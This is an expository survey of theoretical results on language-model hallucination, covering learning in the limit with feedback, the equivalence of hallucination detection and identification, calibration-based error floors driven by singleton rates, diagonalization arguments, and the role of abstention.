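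Feedback on only the generator's own outputs is still enough for it to eventually reach full breadth without errors on any countable collection. Suppose the adversary continues to list K, raters correctly judge every output, and the generator always draws from the whole of the first candidate that fits the examples and feedback so far. If that candidate contains all of K plus other strings, the generator eventually outputs one of the extra strings, and the raters' verdict eliminates the candidate. If the candidate lacks a string of K, the examples eventually eliminate it.

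This works because the generator keeps trying everything its current candidate allows. A generator that outputs only powers of two gets only positive feedback, which never shows that 9 is also valid. Feedback on a model's own answers can therefore correct invalid answers, but it can't by itself supply the valid ones the model never gives.

Limiting the amount of feedback has a more serious effect. In *Language Generation in the Limit: Noise, Loss, and Feedback*, Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang (2025) let the generator ask whether particular strings are valid. They prove that if a generator can eventually stop making errors with a fixed number of questions, however large, some generator can do so without asking any.

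The second generator simulates the first and answers its questions from the examples. It answers "yes" if the string has already appeared and "no" otherwise. A "yes" is always right, and a wrong "no" changes to "yes" when the string appears. Because the number of questions is fixed, this can happen only finitely many times. After the last change, every answer is correct and the two generators behave identically. The theorem concerns generation without breadth, but the same simulation works for identification and for full breadth.

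On the powers-of-two collection, a learner with five questions may find that all five numbers are valid. The target could then still be N or any L_i that contains them. One invalid number would be enough, but no fixed number of questions is guaranteed to find one. With unlimited questions, Bai and colleagues show that a learner can identify the target in every countable collection by asking about each string in turn. If the target is L_1000, the learner identifies it by step 1,001, whatever order the adversary uses.

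Under Gold's rule, a single wrong label in the feedback permanently eliminates the target. A majority vote on each string solves this if raters are right more often than not and err independently, but repetition doesn't help when they share a misconception. A single false string among the examples can also make generation impossible, as Bai and colleagues show by constructing an uncountable collection. For countable collections, *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* notes that Raman and Raman showed generation remains possible after any finite number of false examples.

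Much human feedback consists of comparisons, in which a rater picks the better of two answers. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies a related signal, in which a learner sees pairs of strings and knows that exactly one string in each pair is valid, but not which one. If all the pairs are correct, any collection that can be identified from them can also be identified from valid examples alone, so the pairs do not remove the limit on identification. In the example with the extra number 0, the adversary can pair 0 with each valid number in turn, which reveals no more than a list of valid numbers would. Labeling the valid member of each pair would not help, because 0 is invalid under every candidate. Real raters do indicate which answer they prefer, but both answers may be true, or both false.

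Pairs can be more robust to mistakes, though. Suppose each candidate language omits exactly one integer. With positive examples alone, an adversary allowed one false example can include the missing integer and list every integer, so the learner can't identify the language. But every correct pair contains the missing integer, so a learner can find it by counting how many pairs lack each integer, even if finitely many pairs are wrong.

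### What a finite amount of feedback can do

The result on fixed numbers of questions concerns an endless game with infinitely many candidates. When the collection is finite, questions can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit* (Butoi and Cotterell, 2026) calculates how many examples are enough to guarantee error-free generation for several kinds of language. For ten languages over a two-letter alphabet, each recognized by a five-state machine that never returns to a state it has left, the bound is 2^41 examples, or about 2.2 trillion. With five questions, the bound can fall to 2^21, or about 2.1 million. A hundred false examples would add only 1,000 to the original bound. These are upper bounds, the reduction is not guaranteed for every collection, and the generator may still lack breadth.

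An earlier paper, *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models* (Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues, 2018), also deals with breadth and accepts a small rate of error. In its setting, a learner receives random valid examples and can ask an oracle whether a string is invalid. One motivating case is a model trained on both children's poems and mathematics papers. Without negative feedback, the model may learn to write articles that look like mathematics but contain no valid proofs.

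The learner must produce a model that almost never generates invalid outputs and fits the valid data nearly as well as the best error-free model in a given class. If the learner has to choose a model from that class, the number of questions it needs to ask about whether outputs are valid can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions in the data. If it may build a model outside the class, the number grows only polynomially with the required accuracy and the complexity of the class. A practical amount of feedback can therefore bring the error rate close to zero without a label for every string.

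Breadth is guaranteed only relative to the best error-free model in the class, which may cover little. In one of Hanneke and colleagues' illustrations, the models are rectangles and the valid region has another shape. The smallest rectangle around all the data includes many invalid points, so an error-free rectangle must leave out much of the data.

### When a program can detect hallucinations

Developers would need fewer human labels if a program could detect false outputs by itself. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask when this is possible. In their game, the adversary picks a target language K and the set G of strings that a language model can output. The detector sees the strings of K one at a time and can check whether any given string is in G. At each step it reports whether the model hallucinates,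 meaning that G contains a string outside K. It succeeds if all its reports are correct from some step on.

A hallucination detector exists for a countable collection of languages exactly when the collection is identifiable. The proof shows how to turn a learner into a detector and vice versa.

Suppose first that a learner can identify the language K. At step t, the detector checks the first t strings in a fixed order against the learner's current guess. It reports a hallucination if the model can output any of these strings that is outside the guessed language. Once the learner settles on K and t is large enough to include the first string outside K that the model can output, if there is one, the detector is always right.

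Now suppose a detector exists. At step t, the learner takes the first t candidates and discards any that lack an example seen so far. It then runs the detector on each remaining candidate, treating that candidate as the set of a model's outputs, and names the first one the detector passes. The examples eventually eliminate every candidate before K that lacks a string of K. The detector eventually rejects every one that contains all of K plus other strings, and it passes K itself. The learner therefore settles on K.

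The powers-of-two collection shows how detection fails. Suppose the model can output every positive integer. The adversary lists one L_i after another, as it did against the learner in Gold's game, and moves on from each only when the detector reports a hallucination. The detector must eventually report one, because the model would be hallucinating if the target were that L_i. In the end the adversary has listed every integer, so the target is N. Everything the model can output is therefore true, but the detector has raised infinitely many false alarms.

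Detection is possible for every countable collection when the detector is given examples labeled true and examples labeled false. The detector reports a hallucination if the model can output any string labeled false in those examples. It never raises a false alarm, and it catches every hallucinating model once one of the model's false strings appears among the examples.

This detector is little more than a list of known errors, and it doesn't generalize from them. A report of "no hallucinations" means only that none of the known errors is among the model's possible outputs. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many negative examples reliable detection requires and whether it remains possible when some labels are wrong. They also ask whether it would be enough to check that the density of false outputs is below some threshold.

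### Filters and self-critique

A filter has a different task because it must judge each statement separately. Treating a string as false until it appears among the examples is eventually right for any single string, but a filter that follows this rule passes only text it has already seen. After some finite step, a perfect filter would pass every valid string, seen or unseen, and block every false one. Its verdicts would then be correct labels, which Gold's learner could use to identify K. If the collection is not identifiable, no filter that learns only from valid strings can do this for every target. A filter may block everything except powers of two and lose breadth, or pass more strings and risk passing false ones.

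The same limit applies to a model that reviews its own answers, if it has learned only from valid text. The generator and the reviewer together amount to one larger generator trained the same way, so the impossibility theorem covers them too. This is also true when the reviewer is a separate model with the same kind of training, however capable it is.

Self-review can still reduce errors in practice, because the theorem concerns missing information and many mistakes have other causes. A model may, for example, correct an arithmetic mistake on a second attempt. SelfCheckGPT, a method that Karbasi and colleagues discuss, samples several answers to the same question and treats disagreement between them as a sign of hallucination. This can expose a guess, and a system could use it to decide when not to answer, but it misses any falsehood that the model repeats every time.

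Karbasi and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 and 2024 that fit their theorem. Language models were poor at finding errors in other models' answers, but even a little human feedback made them much better at it. In another experiment, Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on a model's internal states, using sentences labeled true or false, and it clearly outperformed methods based on the model's output probabilities. These results are weak evidence for the theorem, since the older models may have lacked skill. Ordinary training text also contains corrections, fact-checks and denials, so real models receive some negative examples before anyone rates their answers.

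### Which outside evidence lifts the limit

A system can also consult a source outside its training text. This helps with the obstacle the theorem describes to the extent that the source can show when a plausible statement is false.

| Source | When it reveals a falsehood | When it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval of reliable documents | the question has only one answer, or the document lists every true case | the documents don't mention the statement |
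| Proof checker | the output includes a faulty proof, or someone supplies a disproof | nobody has found a proof either way |
| Running a program | the program fails a test | the tests don't cover the mistake |
| Experiment | the result contradicts the statement | the result is ambiguous, or the experiment is impractical |

Retrieval can supply negative examples as well as positive ones, because a true statement can rule out others. A reliable record of someone's birth date, for example, shows that every other date is wrong. But a document that confirms statement 7 in the powers-of-two collection gives no information about statement 9.

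A proof checker can label every string correctly, as Gold's theorem requires, if each string consists of a theorem and its complete formal proof. If the strings are mathematical statements without proofs, a failed search for a proof doesn't show that a statement is false. Hanneke and colleagues give a more limited example, a compiler for the typesetting language LaTeX, which can reject any formula that breaks the language's rules. The compiler checks only form, so a formula that compiles may still be mathematically wrong.

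Karbasi and colleagues call negative examples "fundamentally necessary" for detection, but this is too strong if it means that no other extra information would be enough. Peng, Saberi and Velegkas showed that a learner can identify any language that a computer program can recognize if each example comes with a record of the program's steps. In the powers-of-two collection, a program for L_1000 might compare each number with 1,000, and a record of that comparison would reveal the target. *Language Identification with Succinct Machine-Independent Traces* (2026) shows that a small set of extra tokens can be enough, and that these tokens need not depend on a particular kind of machine. The paper compares them to comments in computer code and the written reasoning of language models. But annotations in real text may not accurately explain why a statement is true.

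The frequencies of valid examples can also provide indirect negative evidence. *Unsupervised Language Acquisition* points out that people learn that there are no three-legged animals without anyone labeling examples as false. *Identification of Probabilities* (2017) argues that, under mild assumptions about the possible distributions, a learner can identify the distribution behind a language from positive examples alone. Suppose a learner knows that 6 would make up 0.1% of the examples if the target were N. If 6 is still missing after 10,000 random examples, N is very unlikely, because the chance of this under N is about 0.005%.

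This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, which allows any distribution that gives each valid string some chance of appearing. If 6 could be as rare as one example in a billion, its absence from 10,000 examples would be almost no evidence that it is invalid. The same is true of obscure facts in real text. A stranger's birth date may appear once in the training data or not at all, so a model can't treat a date's absence as evidence that it is wrong.

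## The error floor for facts seen once in training

The results so far concern endless sequences of examples, and most are about which strings a generator can output or how densely it covers the target. A second family of results applies to models trained on a finite amount of text. These results give a minimum hallucination rate as a percentage, but only for models whose probabilities match the frequencies of the text they are learning to predict.

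Kalai and Vempala proved the first of these results in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024, first posted in 2023). They start from the difference between predicting text and telling the truth. One of their examples is a sentence about where a woman named Alexa Wilkins had lunch last Tuesday and what she ate. People post many sentences like this, so a model that predicts text well must give them a fair amount of probability. But if the model makes up such a sentence, it is almost certainly false.

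### Counting the facts a model has not seen

In Kalai and Vempala's model, each training document states at most one fact, every stated fact is true, and the documents are independent random draws from a fixed distribution. The facts are arbitrary, with no rule connecting them. After training, every statement missing from the data is equally likely to be true, and false statements vastly outnumber true ones. Facts about people's lunches and birthdays roughly fit this description, but inequalities such as 572 < 120,523 do not, because a language model can learn the rule behind them.

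A test of calibration groups all statements by the probability the model gives them. The model is calibrated if the total probability it gives each group equals the group's share of real text. Kalai and Vempala apply this test to whole statements because calibration on single words is a poor guide to whether statements are true. Trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two, are calibrated word by word but mostly produce gibberish.

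Suppose 20% of the statements in future text don't appear in the training data. A calibrated model must then assign about 20% of its probability to unseen statements. Almost all unseen statements are false, and the training data doesn't distinguish the true ones, so almost all of that 20% goes to falsehoods.

Alan Turing found a way to estimate, from the training data alone, the percentage of further examples whose facts are missing from that data. I. J. Good published the method in 1953. The estimate is the percentage of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. Suppose ten examples give the birthdays of five people, one of them four times, another three times and the other three once each. Three of the ten examples concern someone who appears only once, so about 30% of further examples should concern someone new. The estimate works because each training example can stand in for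 a future one. If we set an example aside, its fact is missing from the rest exactly when that fact appeared only once. With 100 million examples, the estimate is within 0.1 percentage points of the true figure with 99% probability.

Kalai and Vempala call this fraction the monofact rate, and later work calls it the singleton rate. Their bound holds with at least 99% probability after n examples:

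hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 · (true statements / false statements) − 7/√n

Miscalibration ranges from 0, for a calibrated model, to 1. Suppose a calibrated model trains on 100 million lunch posts, half of which appear only once, and there are a million false lunches for every real one. At least 49.9% of the lunches the model reports will be false.

The number of facts a model has seen only once matters because it indicates how much the model has never seen, even though the model may well remember those facts. More text lowers the singleton rate, but only slowly if frequencies follow a power law, as word frequencies roughly do. If the k-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/k^1.5, a thousand times more data cuts the singleton rate by a factor of only ten. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025), which applies this reasoning to words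 and word pieces, predicts a slower decline for encyclopedia articles and stories than for competition programming.

### From judging statements to producing them

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general argument than Kalai and Vempala's, covering prompts and abstention, which the earlier bound does not. The argument appeared in Nature in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). Kalai, Nachum and colleagues prove that a model that would do badly at judging whether a given text is valid must also make errors when it produces text.

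Without prompts, the argument uses the following quantities:

- V is the set of valid strings and E the set of plausible false ones. Both are finite.
- p is the distribution of the training text, which contains no errors, and p̂ is the model's distribution.
- err is the hallucination rate, the total probability that p̂ gives to E.
- err_iiv is the model's error rate on an "is it valid?" test. Half of the test strings come from p, and half are random picks from E. The model counts as judging a string valid if it gives the string a probability above 1/|E|.
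- δ is the calibration gap. If T is the set of strings the model judges valid, δ is the difference between the probability of T under p̂ and under p.

For every p without errors and every model p̂,

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The proof treats the two kinds of misjudgment separately. Each false string makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. If the model judges a false string valid, it also generates that string with probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice the string's share of the test. These misjudgments therefore add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

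The other misjudgments are valid strings that the model judges invalid. Let B be the set of all strings it judges invalid. Half the test strings come from p, so twice the error rate from these misjudgments is p(B), the share of real text that falls in B. By the definition of δ, the model generates strings from B with probability at least p(B) − δ. Valid strings account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, because the model generates each valid string in B with probability at most 1/|E|. The rest is the probability of generating false strings from B, and adding the two cases gives the inequality.

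A model that has never seen one person's birthday and cannot decline to answer must choose among 365 dates. If it spreads its probability evenly, each date gets 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as invalid, including the right one. It is wrong on half of the test, and δ is zero because T is empty. The inequality gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

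The inequality holds whatever causes the misjudgments, so it also covers errors unrelated to rare facts. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model that must complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He". Both prompts end in "out of", and the model uses only the last two words, so it can't match "her mind" to the first prompt and "his mind" to the second. If the prompts are equally common and these are the only two answers, the model is wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

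A similar weakness may explain why language models invent references to books and articles. Most publications appear many times in the training data, on web pages, CVs and reference lists, so their singleton rate should be low. Kalai and Vempala concluded that there is no statistical reason that models must invent such references. The more likely cause is that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do, a problem developers can fix without finding new facts.

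### Why pretraining makes the calibration gap small

The inequality gives no useful lower bound on the error rate if δ is large. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers train a language model to predict a large body of text by minimizing the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p̂(x) over strings x drawn from p. Kalai and colleagues show that if δ is large, this loss is not yet minimized.

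Take a trained model, multiply the probability of every string in T by a factor s, and rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The loss becomes

L(s) = L(1) − p(T)·ln s + ln(1 + (s − 1)·p̂(T)).

The slope of this function at s = 1 is p̂(T) − p(T), whose absolute value is δ. If δ is not zero, a small change in s lowers the loss. For example, suppose the model gives T a probability of 60%, but only 50% of real text falls in it. Multiplying the probabilities in T by two thirds and then renormalizing all probabilities brings T down to 50% and reduces the loss. A model flexible enough to make this adjustment should end training with a small δ.

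This is a weak form of calibration, since it concerns one threshold and one total. A model that gives every string the same probability also has a δ of zero. The argument requires the model to be near a minimum of the loss, and a low loss is not enough. Kalai and Vempala describe a model that outputs the word "yay" 99% of the time and otherwise copies an ordinary language model. Its hallucination rate is below 1%, yet its loss is at most about 6.6 bits per document higher than the ordinary model's, which is very little for a long document. Further training would correct this, because "yay" makes up far less than 99% of real text.

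The loss in the argument is also an average over all the text the source could produce, not just the training sample. A model that recites random training examples fits its training set perfectly and never makes an error, but it gives no probability to anything new, so its δ roughly equals the probability of unseen text. When training uses each example only once, the training loss approximates the loss on new text, but many passes over the same data can push a model towards reciting.

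### The floor for arbitrary facts

To get a number from the inequality, Kalai and colleagues return to facts without a pattern. Each prompt c, such as a request for someone's birthday, has one correct answer, picked at random and independently of all the others. The training text sometimes gives the correct answer and sometimes "I don't know", which counts as valid. The singleton rate sr is the number of prompts that the data answer exactly once, ignoring every "I don't know", divided by the number of examples N. If |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to prompt c, then with at least 99% probability every training method produces a model with

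err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

They also describe an efficient training method that produces a calibrated model, with δ = 0, for which with at least 99% probability

err ≤ sr − sr/(max|E_c| + 1) + 13/√N.

The constants are the same in the preprint and in Nature. For birthdays there are 364 wrong dates per person. If the singleton rate is 20% and δ is zero, the bounds are:

| Training examples | Minimum error rate of any calibrated model | Error rate that one calibrated method guarantees |
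|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% | 20.0% |

With 100 million examples, the lowest error rate a calibrated model can reach is therefore between about 18.0% and 20.1%. Other calibrated models can have error rates well above 20.1%. For example, a model that ignores its training data and picks every date at random is calibrated in this sense but almost always wrong.

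The proof of the lower bound, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, treats the answers to unseen prompts as if they were picked at random after training. It can do this because the training data contain no information about those answers. The model's judgments are already fixed by then, so whatever they are, it does no better than a coin toss on the validity test for these prompts. Its err_iiv is therefore at least about half the probability that a new example answers an unseen prompt, and the factor of 2 in the inequality cancels the half. The proof then uses Turing's estimate to replace that probability with the singleton rate.

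The method behind the upper bound memorizes every answer it has seen. For an unseen prompt, it outputs "I don't know" as often as the text source does for that prompt, and otherwise picks an answer at random. Suppose 30% of the source's responses about a certain person are "I don't know". The calibrated model then declines to answer 30% of the time and gives a wrong date about 69.8% of the time. Expressions of ignorance in the training data thus lower the floor without removing it. The model learns from them how often writers admit ignorance, which has little to do with which facts it has learned. The floor would come close to zero only if almost all of the source's responses about people the model hadn't seen were "I don't know".

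The error rate is also an average over prompts that occur as often as they do in the training data. Users who ask mainly about obscure people will see more errors, and those who ask about country capitals will see hardly any.

### Giving up calibration or finding a pattern

Making a model less calibrated does little to escape the floor if the model still produces new statements, as Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation*. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, almost all the probability that any model, calibrated or not, gives to unseen statements falls on false ones. If at most one in a million unseen statements can be true, then with 99% probability at least 99.99% of the model's new statements are false, weighted by how often it makes them. To avoid hallucination entirely, a model must make no statements beyond those in its training data.

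For arbitrary facts, then, the trade-off between hallucination and breadth is nearly complete. Das and Srivastava's result depends on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That assumption fails whenever the data contain a pattern, as in the powers-of-two collection.

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the assumption for scientific hypotheses by supposing that the data make some unseen statements plausible without establishing whether they are true. A model that states them produces, on average, one falsehood for each new truth if each statement has a 50% chance of being true, and nine if the chance is 10%.

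They tested the idea by training two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, to propose a chemical formula for a material with given properties. They varied the share of training examples whose combination of elements appeared only once, from none to all. As the share rose, both models recovered more of the materials that had entered a database after the training data were collected. They also tested gpt-oss-20b on unseen materials from the same period as the training data, and both correct new formulas and false ones became more common as the share rose. Training the model on the same examples three or five times worsened its calibration and eliminated the gain in correct formulas. The singletons in this experiment are combinations of elements, which follow a learnable pattern, so the result does not directly test the floor for arbitrary facts.

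### Testing the floor with controlled data

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship more directly. Nobody can easily count how often each fact appears in the training data of a large commercial model, so they built their own training sets. They repeated each fact a number of times drawn from a Pareto distribution, which produces many copies of a few facts and few copies of the rest. They set the singleton rate by changing the shape of the distribution.

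Their first models were bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before. They trained each model on 10,000 samples of film facts, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. Such a model can begin with one film and finish with the genre and year of another by the same director. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. When the singleton rate is near 100%, Kalai and Vempala's bound permits a hallucination rate as low as 50% only if the model is badly calibrated, and miscalibration did rise with the singleton rate.

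Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four older language models, two T5 and two GPT-2, on 10,000 invented biographies, each with seven attributes such as birth date and employer. Training sets with fewer singletons again led to fewer hallucinations. Miao and Kearns also deliberately made the models less calibrated by repeating a small random selection of the training examples. At a singleton rate of about 28%, repeating 5% of the examples ten times in the last third of training cut the smallest T5 model's hallucination rate by about 40%. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly the same, whereas with ordinary training it would have continued to improve.

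The theory does not explain how the timing of repetition affected hallucination. In the GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, repetition late in training increased hallucination, while repetition at the start reduced it by only 8–10%. In the T5 models, early repetition did not change the final rate. Miscalibration makes a low error rate possible but does not guarantee it.

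The T5 result fits the bound, since the singleton rate stayed the same while miscalibration rose and errors fell. The model probably also lost some breadth. Miao and Kearns attribute the effect to the model concentrating its probability on facts it is confident about, and they warn that it may produce the repeated facts too often. Their four measures cover errors and calibration, but not how many different facts the model still produces. The study is small by current standards, and Kalai and Vempala, whose theorem it tests, reviewed it. It supports the direction of the relationship better than any exact formula, because the size of the effect varied considerably between models and datasets.

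### How the floor differs from the limit theorems

The impossibility theorem for full breadth does not apply to birthdays, because one complete list of birthdays cannot contain a different complete list. The error floor still applies while some people have not yet appeared in the data. Unlike the obstacle in the powers-of-two collection, it disappears once everyone has appeared.

The limit theorem is a worst-case result, whereas the floor holds with 99% probability when the facts are random, so a developer can't count on avoiding it by luck. The floor applies only to calibrated generators, though, while the limit theorem doesn't require calibration. A generator that outputs only powers of two is exempt from the floor because it gives no probability to most of what the text contains.

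Unlike the limit theorem, the error floor can be used to predict which subjects a model will hallucinate about and roughly how often. But it applies only to a model that is still calibrated to its training text, as models usually are right after pretraining. Developers then train models further, often to reduce false answers, and Kalai and colleagues argue that a finished system can avoid hallucination by declining to answer.

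### Calibration to text and calibration of stated confidence

The arbitrary-facts bound also shows how far a model must depart from calibration, measured by δ, to avoid errors. In the example with 100 million training examples, err + δ is at least 18.0%, so a model that gives false birthdays 5% of the time must have a δ of at least 13%, and one that never does must have a δ of at least 18%. Kalai and colleagues conclude that "aligned models should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated".

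Calibration here means only calibration to text, so this is not a recommendation to make models overconfident. Suppose a model answers "I don't know" whenever someone asks for the birthday of a person it has never seen. Writers seldom say this about birthdays, so the phrase appears far more often in the model's answers than in its training text, and δ is large. The mismatch doesn't harm users, who want the right date or an honest refusal.

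Calibration of stated confidence is a different property. A model has it if about 70% of the answers it describes as 70% certain are right. The model that declines can have it too, so the theorem is no reason to give it up.

Good calibration of stated confidence does not prevent hallucination. Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions, reports the gap between models' stated confidence and their accuracy, and most models had gaps above 70% when Kalai and colleagues wrote. They point out that a model that always claims 0% confidence would have a gap of zero if all its answers were wrong, and a gap of 100% if they were all right, even though it would then never hallucinate.

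The best-known evidence that later training harms calibration comes from another measure. OpenAI compared the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to the options A, B, C and D on multiple-choice questions with how often those options were right. The match was close after pretraining and clearly worse after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala present this as consistent with their theory, as do Kalai and colleagues, but the evidence is indirect because the theory concerns the frequencies of whole statements in text. A model can also avoid false statements without losing this kind of calibration, which gives it better grounds for deciding when to decline.

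## Why a system must be able to abstain, and what abstaining costs

A model that declines to give birthdays it has never seen escapes the error floor. A more general argument leads to the conclusion that any system must be able to decline if it is to answer a wide range of questions without ever being wrong:

1. If a system has to give a definite answer to every question, some of its answers will be wrong.
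2. A system that makes no errors therefore needs an output that asserts nothing, such as "I don't know".
3. The system also needs some way of choosing that output on the right questions.

### Why forced answers must sometimes be wrong

A system often needs to abstain because it lacks information. A system that has to name the birthday of someone absent from its training data can only guess. More data or a search engine would help with birthdays, but for some kinds of question no amount of data is enough.

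The standard example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program eventually stops or runs forever. Suppose a system, itself a computer program, answers "yes" or "no" to every question of this kind. Someone could then write a program P that runs a copy of the system to predict whether P will stop, then does the opposite. The system's answer about P is therefore wrong. It must also be wrong about infinitely many other programs. If it made only finitely many errors, a programmer could correct them with a table of exceptions and so solve the halting problem, which no program can do. *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) treats this result as familiar and extends it to every set whose membership no program can decide.

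Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, even for answers that a program could compute. In their model, every question s has exactly one correct answer f(s), and language models learn from pairs of questions and answers. Let s_0, s_1, s_2, ... be all the questions, and let h_0, h_1, h_2, ... be all the models in some family, at every stage of their training. A program must be able to list the family, which could be, for example, all models whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length.

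We can choose f so that f(s_i) differs from h_i's answer to s_i for every i. Every model on the list then gets at least one question wrong. If f(s_i) instead differs from the answers of all the models from h_0 to h_i, each model h_k is wrong on every question from s_k onwards. A program can compute f by running the models and picking a different answer, so f is computable even though no model on the list computes it.

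This argument, known as diagonalization, proves less than the paper's title suggests. It takes the models as given and constructs f to contradict them, so f need not resemble the facts of any real subject. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli infer that real models must hallucinate because their formal world is part of the real one, but it doesn't follow that a particular model must err on the questions people ask. They also note that their theorem doesn't cover models with another source of information about f, such as a database.

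Time limits provide more ordinary examples. Writing out every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet takes at least 2^n steps, so a model with a modest running time can't do it when n is large. Kalai and colleagues mention decryption, where "I don't know" is a valid answer because a system without the key may have no feasible way to recover the message.

### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

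Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal argument and strengthen it by proving that there is a single assignment of correct answers on which every possible language model errs infinitely often. But they point out that an infinite set of questions can have a tiny probability. For example, if users ask question number i with probability 1/2^i, all the questions after the twentieth together have a probability of about one in a million.

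Enough training data can provably bring the probability of error as close to zero as desired, no matter which answers are correct or how often each question comes up. This requires that the training questions be drawn independently from the same distribution as the users' questions, and that every training answer be acceptable.

Suzuki and colleagues' proof uses a method called the Rote Memorizer, which stores the training answers and returns an empty string for any question it hasn't seen. It needs enough data to have seen nearly every short question. Suppose the alphabet has 27 characters and only 0.4% of questions are longer than 20 characters. Their formula then requires about 2 × 10^34 examples to guarantee an error rate below 1% with 99% probability. They acknowledge that the number can be huge, and show that no method can do much better in the worst case without further assumptions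 about language.

Their theorem is a good argument against the claim that diagonalization explains the errors of real models, but it gives no reason to expect those errors to become negligible with realistic amounts of data.

The proof counts the empty string as an error unless it is an acceptable answer. If the proof treated the empty string as "I don't know", the Rote Memorizer would never make an error, even after a single training example. The 10^34 examples would then only increase the number of questions it could answer.

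### A system that never hallucinates

Kalai and colleagues use a similar program as a counterexample to the claim that hallucination is inevitable. It has a database of fixed questions and answers, such as "What is the chemical symbol for gold?", and a calculator for well-formed sums such as 3 + 8. It responds to everything else with "I don't know". If the database is correct, the program never hallucinates.

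Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli agree that a model that never answers never hallucinates, although their formal definition counts every output other than the correct answer, f(s), as an error, including "I don't know". They add that a model that answers any question outside its training data will be wrong for some choice of f. This is true of a calculator, because some f makes 3 + 8 equal 12, but its designers know the rules of addition and can rule out that f. Designers can achieve zero error when they know enough about a subject to restrict the system to questions it can answer.

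The fallback response must assert nothing about the question, as with "I don't know", so that it cannot be a false answer. Suzuki and colleagues point out that when asked whether the continuum hypothesis is true, a system can correctly respond that the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor disprove it. That response is unsuitable as a fallback because it makes a definite claim, which would be false of many other mathematical statements.

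The generation game has no equivalent of "I don't know", and Kleinberg and Wei still required a new string at every step in November 2026. This requirement does less harm than requiring a system to answer questions, because the generator selects its own subject.

The game also allows any finite number of errors. Otherwise, a generator would have to abstain at every step in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's example of arithmetic progressions with extra numbers, because no unseen number is ever guaranteed to be valid.

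### Deciding when to give up

The database program recognizes the questions it can answer by matching them exactly. Recognizing them becomes harder when users can phrase the same question in many ways. In *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024) study systems that try to solve a problem correctly however someone words it.

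In one example, a patient needs a fixed total dose of a drug in the shortest time and can receive it through two treatments, which deliver it at rates a_1 and a_2. The solution is to use only the faster treatment, or any division between the two if the rates are equal. A question may state each rate directly or supply a program that computes its digits. For certain collections of such problems, some program answers every problem correctly if each comes in only one wording. But any system that accepts every wording and always answers will be wrong infinitely often.

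The difficulty is telling whether two numbers are equal. If all the digits so far agree, the next one may differ, or the numbers may agree forever. A system that always answers has to choose an answer at some point, and someone with access to its code can write a question whose later digits make that answer wrong. In the programming language MATLAB, this question needs at most about 3,300 characters more than the system's own code. The example matters more for theory than for medicine, because a system that compares many digits before answering will fail only on nearly equal rates, where the wrong choice loses the patient almost no time.

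Bastounis and colleagues' solution is to let the system give up after a time limit of M minutes, set by the user. If the system finds a difference between the rates within that time, it gives the answer and a proof. Otherwise it says "I don't know". It is never wrong, and it answers for any two unequal rates if M is large enough. No program can replace the limit by identifying in advance the questions it would never answer, because it would have to recognize when two rates are equal.

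Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, warns that this theorem does not apply directly to current language models, because nobody has shown that they reason consistently in the required sense. Practical abstention methods also don't reproduce the theorem's exact division between questions to answer and questions to decline. They estimate when an answer is likely to be wrong, and the estimate can be wrong too.

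### Three ways to make "I don't know" available

Every language model can abstain in the weakest sense, by outputting "I don't know." *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) describes hallucination as a failure of control rather than of knowledge. Signals favoring abstention appear in the model's late layers, but they do not override an earlier commitment to answer. If this is right, a model can contain evidence that it should decline and still produce a false answer.

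Developers can also put the decision in a separate program, or gate, outside the model. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested a gate that uses three measures:

- how far three answers to the same question agree
- how similar the answer is when the question is rephrased
- how many of the answer's words come from the documents supplied with the question

The gate blocks an answer if the average of these scores, each between 0 and 1, is below 0.45. In a small test on older models, it let through all ten answers to questions answerable from the documents. But when two documents contradicted each other, GPT-4o tended to pick one and repeat its claim consistently. The gate let through seven of ten such answers. Instructing GPT-4o to abstain when evidence was insufficient prevented all these errors, but made it decline one of the ten answerable questions.

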